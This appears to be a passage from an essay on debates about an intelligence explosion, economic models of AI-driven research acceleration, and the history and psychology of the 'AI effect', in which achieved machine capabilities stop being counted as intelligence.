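François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and later the ARC-AGI tests, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In a summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence is situational, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a whole culture. He also says that the bottleneck at present is our environment, not our brains, and that human intelligence is largely outside the brain, in our civilisation. If he is right, a machine with a better brain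 would still have to wait for the rest of the system to improve. According to the website Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace, as he thinks science does.

Kelly makes a similar point about "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but someone still has to check them against the real system.

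All this is good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer in an afternoon, but weaker reason to doubt that better brains matter. Chollet complained that people who believe in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner an almost supernatural ability to shape the world. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. A chimpanzee raised in a human household has much the same surroundings as the children there, but it never learns to read. Training on text has also given LLMs a large part of the intelligence stored in our civilisation.

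MIRI also pointed out that machines can improve quickly without redesigning themselves. AlphaGo Zero, for example, improved quickly even though people designed it throughout. So even a proof that runaway self-improvement is impossible would not rule out other routes to superintelligence.

Chollet's essay circulates under two titles, one with "impossibility" and one with "implausibility", and the milder word suits the argument better. His views on general intelligence have shifted. According to the 2017 summary, there is no such thing, but by 2019, in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he was calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, which is trying to build AGI. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn his case against an intelligence explosion, and that case is consistent with pursuing AGI, since AGI could arrive and then improve at a steady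 pace.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

In 2017 nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research, but economists have now begun to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. But this loop can die away if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

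In their model, progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining number then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

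Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be smaller. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

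That conclusion is fragile. They list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the condition would already be met. They acknowledge that the calculation is rough and say they have almost no evidence about the effect of capability on research.

Later that month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined what would happen if AI took over all the work of AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use "explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which no real machine could achieve.

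In Chan and colleagues' simplest model, once research is fully automated, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

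The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include values at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

Chan and colleagues name other obstacles that fit Chollet's argument. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. If experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. They agree that the threshold has not yet been reached, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding.

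Rapid progress is not enough to show that the self-improvement loop has taken off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another paper from September 2026, uses a model like those for epidemics to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It shows that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and can start to feed on itself before anyone notices a change of speed. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no measure on which AI was doubling at regular intervals. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months, but this could simply be the result of more money and more chips.

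An acceleration might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and later in messier fields. This resembles Kelly's picture of minds that exceed ours in some dimensions but not others. Kelly was also right that growth has to stop somewhere. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.

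If r were 0.5, an explosion driven by software alone would be very unlikely. AI could still keep improving as long as companies kept adding chips and researchers, which is how it has improved so far. An r of 0.5 would not imply that AI stops improving at the level of the best people.

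## How achieved capabilities stop being called AI

In the AI effect, people see a machine do something they thought no machine could do, and decide that the task never required intelligence rather than that the machine has some. The term also describes how some techniques from AI research work so well that they become ordinary software and nobody calls them AI any more.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, noted that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. He argued that a good chess program would therefore force them either to admit that a machine might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Turing, writing in the same year, expected the first outcome. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, he predicted that in fifty years the public would have no qualms about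 saying that computers think.

Turing had already met people who said a machine would never be kind or have a sense of humour. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were mostly ugly, good for one narrow job and able to store very little. Describing how a machine might do such things made little impression on them. They thought the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", was "really rather base". If they would respond this way to any method, they are objecting to there being a method at all, and every program will fail, as would the brain if neuroscientists ever worked out how it thinks.

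Turing also compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. When we can explain one of the mind's operations mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind, strip it off and look underneath. He asked whether we would ever reach the real mind this way, or only a last skin with nothing in it. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument, but it describes the AI effect well.

### What the sayings describe

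In *Quote*, O'Toole (2024) traced sayings about the AI effect from 1971 to 2017. In the earliest, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael described AI as a collective name for problems that we don't yet know how to solve properly by computer.

The best-known statement of this idea comes from Larry Tesler, who helped invent cut-and-paste editing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and named it Tesler's Theorem. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". On O'Toole's list, that wording first appears in 2017, when Garry Kasparov quoted it.

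Hofstadter's version is about which problems belong to a field of research, while Tesler's is about a quality that people claim for themselves. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Anthropologists similarly used to define humans as the animals that make tools, until Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making them in 1960. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

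John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", supposedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Three well-known books about AI quote this, and O'Toole found that all three rely on a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is from October 2011, the month McCarthy died. McCarthy may well have said it, but nobody seems to have found it in anything he wrote.

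The sayings describe at least three changes, which can happen separately:

| What changes | A saying about it |
|---|---|
| Another field absorbs a technique, which loses the label "AI" | "If it's useful, it isn't AI" (anonymous, 1982) |
| A task stops counting as a sign of intelligence | "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" (Tesler) |
| A performance loses its appeal once people know how it works | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" (anonymous, 1982) |

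In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described two ways that achieved capabilities stop being called AI. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. In a passage that Wikipedia's *AI effect* article quotes, she also called it an "odd paradox" that successful AI programs soon became part of whatever field found them useful. Unlike the critics, the people who absorbed these programs into their own fields may have had no opinion about whether the programs thought.

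### Techniques that leave the field

Raphael's own work is a good example of absorption. In 1968 he, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson published A* (pronounced "A star"), a method for finding routes, which they had developed for an early mobile robot called Shakey. At each step, A* continues from the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose the robot could continue from a window 3 metres from the start and about 9 from the goal, or from a door 5 metres from the start and about 4 from the goal. The totals are 12 and 9, so A* tries the door first. As long as the estimates are never too high, A* will find a shortest route. Video games now use it to move characters around, and Packt's *always one step ahead* describes it as a commonplace algorithm that was once a novel AI technique.

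Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of writing into text that a computer can search or edit, was once a core problem of AI. In 1960 Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser described in *Scientific American* how a program could recognise hand-printed letters by checking each one for simple features and learning from examples which features went with which letters.

In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and later the amounts on cheques. By 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day. LeCun's team published the work in a journal for electrical engineers and called it document recognition, and the banks thought of it as a cheque reader. It was a convolutional network, the kind that did so well on ImageNet in 2012 and helped make neural networks central to AI. People called this kind of network document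 recognition in 1998 and AI fifteen years later for reasons unrelated to its design.

Marvin Minsky thought AI looked like a failure because its successes stopped being called AI. He wrote in 1990 that useful discoveries in AI quickly became specialties with their own names, and that outsiders then asked why the central field had made so little progress. They were judging AI only by the work that was still called AI.

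AI researchers helped to bring this about. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observed that commercial robots drew on twenty years of AI research but had become too practical to interest many AI specialists. Some definitions of the field have the same result. One aim of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, was to get machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" (quoted in Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*). A problem is no longer reserved for humans once a machine solves it, so a field defined this way loses every problem it solves, even if nobody is prejudiced against machines.

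McCarthy, one of the proposal's four authors, later used a definition without this flaw. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he defines AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, so the term can cover machines that already work.

In some cases the technique changed. O'Toole mentions symbolic mathematics, where early AI researchers wanted programs that could factorise polynomials and do calculus with symbols. In 1961 Minsky's student James Slagle wrote a program that tackled first-year integration problems by trying likely steps, roughly as a student would. Later programs relied much more on systematic procedures, and the subject now belongs to the study of algorithms. Dropping the AI label makes some sense when programs work very differently from the original ones, but that doesn't explain why A* and the cheque reader lost it.

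### AI winters and the return of the label

Researchers also had a financial reason to avoid the term "AI". An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and public interest in it collapse, usually after inflated promises. The two main winters ran from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 through the 1990s. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both lived through the earlier winter, warned businesses that enthusiasm for AI was out of control, and three years later the billion-dollar AI industry began to collapse.

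Many researchers then described their work as machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems. *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that some had avoided saying "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

IBM was just as cautious about calling Deep Blue AI. Its website about the matches against Kasparov hardly mentioned AI, and in a list of common questions, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf, a computer scientist, objected that this answer was inaccurate, typical of the field and harmful to it. He was right that it was inaccurate, because Deep Blue chose its moves with search methods that came from AI research.

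The label "AI" slowly became respectable again. In 2007 Michael Swaine announced in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that it was OK to talk about AI again, noting that the field had made real progress despite a "seemingly genetic propensity to overpromise". After neural networks began to succeed in the 2010s, the term spread to nearly all of machine learning. Artzi says in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that the term came from outside, through funding initiatives and publicity, and that machine learning researchers did not adopt it willingly.

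Companies have since applied the term loosely. David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, complained in Communications of the ACM that he had waited more than fifty years for a scientific definition of AI, while sellers now claimed to use it in washing machines. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the work of about 40 per cent of them. In some cases outside websites, rather than the companies themselves, had chosen the label. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their use of AI.

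Emily Bender, one of the linguists behind the octopus argument, thinks the breadth of the term "AI" is a sales technique. Bender (2026) argues that putting chess programs, translation software, recommendation systems, face matching and LLMs under one name suggests that they are a single technology. This is a fair complaint about advertising, but the grouping is much older than the current market. Shannon suggested in 1950 that the methods of a chess program might also lead to machines that translate languages.

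O'Toole remarks that the habit of no longer calling something AI once it works may be obsolete. LLMs work well enough that hundreds of millions of people use them, and people still call them AI. Yet many of the same people deny that LLMs are intelligent. People apply the label "AI" to much more software than they did in the 1990s, but they have still narrowed their idea of intelligence.

### Chess

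Chess is the standard example of a task that stopped counting as AI. In 1950, Shannon set out the basic method for a program to play it. The program gives every position a score. His rough formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total and adjusts for factors such as weak pawns. The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side will choose its best move. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

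Later programs saved time with alpha-beta pruning, which several people, including Simon and McCarthy, invented independently, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. In Shannon's example, a program that has already found a move worth +1 can abandon the next move as soon as it finds the reply that leaves White with −7. It doesn't need to check Black's other replies, because they can only make that move worse for White.

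In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They knew Shannon's method but expected good chess to require something closer to human judgement about which moves to examine. Simon's failed ten-year forecast was also published that year. Its one proviso, as quoted by the website AGIRecord, was "unless the rules bar it from competition".

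In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book that made Tesler's remark famous, Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat everyone. He guessed that no program that only played chess could do it. He thought a program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and if you asked it for a game, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match 4–2. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Shannon had predicted this change, and Hofstadter made it openly. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites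 him as a critic of people who redraw the borders of intelligence to keep machines out, though by that standard he had done so himself.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The papers in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), from a workshop of the main American AI society, include "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". According to Vardi's article in Communications of the ACM, McCarthy was disappointed that the machine had won by sheer computing power and not by the deep understanding of expert players. McCarthy thought that competing in tournaments had come "at scientific cost". He wrote in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have done if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies. He is the person most often quoted on the AI effect, but his complaint was that the programs captured only part of what human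 players do, not that chess takes no intelligence.

Anyone who followed computer chess already knew roughly how Deep Blue would work. Its success showed Hofstadter and others that the known method was enough, without revealing any new trick. In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey explains the whole AI effect similarly, by saying that tasks people thought would need strong AI (used loosely to mean AGI) turned out to be possible with weak AI. This describes Hofstadter's change of mind well, but it doesn't settle whether downgrading chess was reasonable.

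Some people dismissed Deep Blue without changing their standards. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that computers keep performing feats that look like thinking because they can do everything we know how to tell them to do, but that none of it is thinking. Searle argued similarly when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, saying that Watson didn't know it had won. He had held since 1980 that no performance could prove understanding, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his standards.

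Attention soon shifted to other games. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at go, but it took nineteen. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, questioned whether victories at chess mattered for AI, since everything a player needs to know is on the board. In poker the other players' cards are hidden, but by 2017 programs were beating leading professionals at the two-player game.

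These are the reactions of a few researchers and journalists, and it takes experiments to find out whether most people respond the same way.

### When people learn how it works

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and answered by rule. According to SKMurphy's *Quotes for Entrepreneurs Curated in July 2026* (2026), a mention of a mother or father would trigger "Tell me about your parents." Other rules repeated the user's words with the pronouns swapped. When a woman wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. ELIZA had no information about boyfriends or parents beyond these rules.

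Weizenbaum began his paper on ELIZA by predicting that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum said he wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA. They could do so and still believe that conversation requires intelligence, because they were reconsidering only one program and not, as Hofstadter had with chess, the activity itself.

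In 2002, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks said that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people call it just a computation.

Kismet, a robot at MIT, had a face that could express emotions, but sometimes it had to recalibrate its eyes by turning them as far as they would go to the right, then left, up and down. While it did this, its face expressed nothing. *Flesh Machines* reports that students in the lab usually found this unsettling, because a lifelike object suddenly stopped being lifelike. The students had known all along that Kismet was a machine, so seeing the machinery at work seems to have mattered more than knowing about it.

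Learning how a program works can be a good reason to think less of it. Turing accepted that a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet would be an "easy contrivance". Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA shows where the program will fail, since anyone who knows the rules can type a sentence that gets a silly answer. People often say that an LLM only predicts the next word. This describes its basic training accurately, but nobody can use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong, so it is a much weaker reason to dismiss the answers.

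### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum's explanation didn't work on everyone. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that people had talked to ELIZA intimately, as if it were a person. SKMurphy quotes his conclusion that very short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

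The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a simple program with far more understanding than it has. Hofstadter's example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. Robots can produce the effect without words. Brooks worked on a humanoid robot called Cog, which moved its eyes and then its head towards a sound. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he says that it had very little inside it and still seemed "eerily human to people".

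Weizenbaum may have read too much into his secretary's request. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. His daughter Miriam later criticised his account because he saw only the secretary's foolishness and missed her need for somewhere to put her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA, to keep up the illusion. They must have had some idea of how little the program understood.

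The ELIZA effect and the AI effect lead to opposite mistakes, but the same person can make both. In her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace warned that people tend to overrate something new and remarkable, then undervalue it once they discover they were wrong. If she was right, the ELIZA effect may sometimes cause the AI effect, because people who overestimate a program at first may overcorrect when they learn how it works.

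## Experiments on how people change their standards

While AlphaGo was beating the world's best go players, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists at Stanford, noticed that people often sounded defensive when they talked about it. They would turn to what AI still couldn't do, and dismiss each new success as just mimicry and pattern matching. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that Santoro and Monin then ran to see how people in general respond to news of AI advances.

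The experiments were based on social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly through the groups they belong to, and define those groups by contrast with others. If people treat AI as a rival group, they might respond to its progress by changing their idea of what makes humans special.

### Traits that people call essential

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI already shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language, doing computations and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive of humans, such as being moral, holding beliefs, feeling love and having a sense of humour. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, but people rated humans as more capable of all 20, even doing computations.

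In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't.

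The project had five studies and 5,111 participants. One later experiment tested whether the shift came from thinking of something non-human in human terms, which people can do with a tree as well as a computer. Another tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. Neither explanation accounted for the shift, and in the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

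Santoro and Monin call their result the "AI effect", which is confusing, because they didn't ask anyone about intelligence. Somebody who says that love is essential to being human may still think that logic takes intelligence and that a computer that uses logic has some. The ratings for logic and language count slightly against the AI effect in the usual sense, since people could easily have rated both lower and didn't.

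It is also unclear whether the participants changed their standards. As Monin points out, people used to name language and reason as the defining human traits when they compared themselves with animals. Someone could say "language" when thinking about dogs and "love" when thinking about computers, and both answers could be right. Reading an article about AI may only have led participants to compare humans with computers.

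### A different result in China

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments with 920 participants in China that found almost the reverse pattern. The researchers distinguished agency, the capacity to think and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the first experiment, they split 240 people into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and the third read nothing. All three groups then rated the importance of seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought.

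The people who had read about capable robots gave these abilities an average of 4.65 out of 7, against 5.01 for those who had read nothing. A common way to express the size of such a difference is Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

d = (5.01 − 4.65) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.46

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that about two-thirds of the people who read nothing gave a higher rating than the average reader of the article about capable robots.

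A second experiment, with 350 people, confirmed the drop for agency, while ratings for the distinctively human traits of desires, emotions and personality stayed the same. So people in China gave lower ratings to what robots could do, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants gave higher ratings to the distinctive traits and did not change their ratings of the shared ones. According to *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Cha and colleagues (2020) had also found no drop for the traits that machines threatened.

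The Chinese researchers suggest that the earlier studies used traits that people had long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so participants had little room to lower their ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Santoro and Monin's list also included language and communication. The wording of the question may matter more. The Chinese participants rated whether each ability was "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale with robots at one end and humans at the other. Participants who had just read that chatbots communicate well might have moved their answers towards the robots without thinking that communication matters any less to people. Even then, the average stayed on the human side.

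The researchers attribute the drop partly to "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the line between humans and machines is disappearing. They measured it with statements such as "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines". People who had read about capable robots agreed more strongly (5.10 versus 4.09 out of 7). But someone can agree that the boundary is blurred without feeling threatened by it.

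A third experiment tried to vary the threat directly. The researchers told half of 330 people that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and told the other half that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were different. The first group gave agency lower ratings, though the difference accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variation. That group had also just read an argument that robots think much as people do, and may have felt threatened by it or may simply have believed it.

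### Judging art

*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art, examines the standards people apply to actual works by comparing discussions in Reddit art forums and critical reviews on the art website Artnet from before the release of ChatGPT with those from after it. After the release, people treated criteria that don't apply to AI as more important and valuable than criteria that do. Presumably, what an artist went through to make a work is a criterion that doesn't apply to AI, and the balance of its colours is one that does.

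This kind of comparison can't show what caused the change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months after image generators such as Midjourney opened to the public, and artists were already arguing about them. People may have mentioned an artist's intentions more often because somebody had raised the subject, without caring about intentions any more than before.

The researchers therefore added a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis later. Some participants judged an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others judged only human-made sculptures. Those who had started with the AI-made sculpture put more weight on criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human's work. This is better evidence of a changed standard than the forum posts, and it suggests that the change isn't simply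 a double standard, since people applied it to human artists too.

Other experiments keep the work the same and change only the label. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, ran four of these, with 1,708 participants. When an artwork was labeled as made by AI, people liked it less, thought it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was larger among people who believed more strongly that creativity is unique to humans. Guanzhong Du, one of the researchers, says in UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) that people preferred whichever work had the human label, no matter who had made it.

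That headline overstates the data. Someone who already believes that only humans can be creative has to rate AI work low on creativity, whether or not they feel threatened. If they held that belief before any machine could paint, their standard hasn't changed. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* notes that the experiments didn't establish why people with this belief rate AI art lower, and that all the participants came from two rich Western countries.

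A label can also be relevant information. A painting loses most of its value when its owner learns that it is a forgery, though the paint hasn't changed, and few people think this is irrational. If creativity depends partly on how a work was made, raters should care who made it. People who say they judge only what they can see or hear, but change their minds when the label changes, are harder to defend.

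Other studies have found similar penalties. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that people devalued art labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't tell it from human-made art. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes a study that found the same bias against AI writing and suggests that the bias is very hard to remove. But in *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity*, people marked AI down only when a product was highly useful. The bias was especially strong among people who felt more threatened by generative AI, which fits Millet and colleagues' explanation better than their own data do.

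### Seeing people as more mechanical

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a humanlike machine can make people think less highly of other people. We would expect the opposite if people defended human uniqueness whenever a machine came close to matching humans.

In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. Everyone then considered three proposals for treating workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. The people who had watched the dance supported these proposals more, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 7 compared with 2.64 for the parkour group (d = 0.38).

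Kim and McGill call the process assimilation. When a machine seems enough like a person, people put the two in the same category. Their impression of the machine then rises and their impression of people falls, which brings the two impressions closer together.

In another experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI either as emotionally gifted or as unable to feel anything. They then placed AI and a typical stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully mature human being. Those who read that AI was emotionally gifted put AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, while those who read that it couldn't feel put AI at 27 and the stranger at 83. There was no neutral article, so praise for AI may have lowered the stranger's score, or the claim that AI can't feel may have raised it.

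The same people then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between a chance to win an Amazon gift card and a chance to win a Costco one. Of those who had read about emotionally gifted AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon, against 52 per cent of the others. Kim and McGill take this as a sign that the first group cared less about the workers. It may be, but an enthusiastic article about AI could also make people feel warmer towards a technology company.

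In an experiment with 651 people, some read about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions, some about an AI that makes medical diagnoses and, as a neutral comparison, some about a program that summarises surveys. They then rated people in general on a 7-point scale with items such as being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average was 3.13 after the therapist, 2.84 after the diagnostic program and 2.77 after the survey program. The difference between the last two is too small to mean anything. Participants therefore saw people as more mechanical after reading about an AI that seemed to understand feelings, but not after reading about one that was merely clever.

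Kim and McGill also reversed the result. They showed 451 people the same videos of Atlas and told half of them that it could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. The dancing robot led to more dehumanisation than the one doing parkour among people who weren't told this (3.32 against 2.99), but less among those who were (2.83 against 3.16). A robot that was plainly unlike a person apparently reminded people of how they differ from robots. Feelings of threat did not explain either result.

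These findings don't directly contradict Santoro and Monin's, because Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, whereas Kim and McGill mostly asked how much of it people have. Someone may decide both that warmth is what makes us human and that most people don't have much of it.

### From the laboratory to the debate about AI

None of these experiments directly tests the AI effect in its usual sense. To do that, researchers would have to ask people whether a task takes intelligence, wait until a machine can do it, and then ask the same people again. They would also need to ask for reasons, because someone may change their answer after learning something about the task.

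Most participants were members of the public who answered online, usually a few minutes after reading or watching something, so it is not clear how long the changes last. Santoro and Monin write in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools every day have stopped feeling threatened. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing, but this was a guess.

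The arguments over AGI mostly involve researchers, who know far more about how the systems work and often have careers that depend on the answer. They could be more or less prone to defensive judgements than the public. The closest evidence here about experts is the Artnet reviews, which come from experts on art rather than AI. An average shift in online volunteers' ratings can't show whether Hofstadter was being defensive when he decided that chess didn't require thought.

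Someone with a motive for making a claim can still be right. Suppose a translator who is worried about her job says that a translation program misses the jokes. Her worry may explain why she looked for the flaw, but anyone can check whether the jokes are in the translation. The same check applies if an employee who owns shares in the company that sells the program says it gets every joke. A motive is a good reason to examine a claim more closely, and to be wary when there is no way to check it.

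Monin answered the remark about mimicry and pattern matching by pointing out that humans also learn by imitation and rely on many faulty shortcuts. This is a better answer than calling the remark defensive, because people who make the remark then have to explain why imitation should count against a machine but not a child.

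## When changing the test is justified

A critic who drops a test after a machine passes it may be protecting a conclusion, or may have learned that the test was weaker than it looked. The critic's motive doesn't settle whether the test was weak. It helps to treat the pass as evidence and work out how much it should change anyone's mind.

### What a win at chess was worth

Bayes's rule, a basic theorem of probability, can be written in terms of odds:

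odds after a result = odds before it × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose that in 1980 a woman called Ana hears that a new machine will play the world chess champion. (All the numbers here are invented.) She puts the odds that it has general intelligence at 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10 per cent. She thinks that a machine with general intelligence would have a 0.9 chance of winning, and that a narrow chess program would have a chance of only 0.01. The machine wins, so her new odds are

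1/9 × 0.9/0.01 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91 per cent.

Then Ana learns that a narrow program can beat anyone if it searches through enough positions. She raises its chance of winning to 0.9 and does the sum again:

1/9 × 0.9/0.9 = 1/9

The same win now leaves her at 10 per cent, where she started. She has changed her estimate of what a narrow program can do, but not her idea of general intelligence. Bailey made the same point, without numbers, about tasks that turned out to be possible with weak AI.

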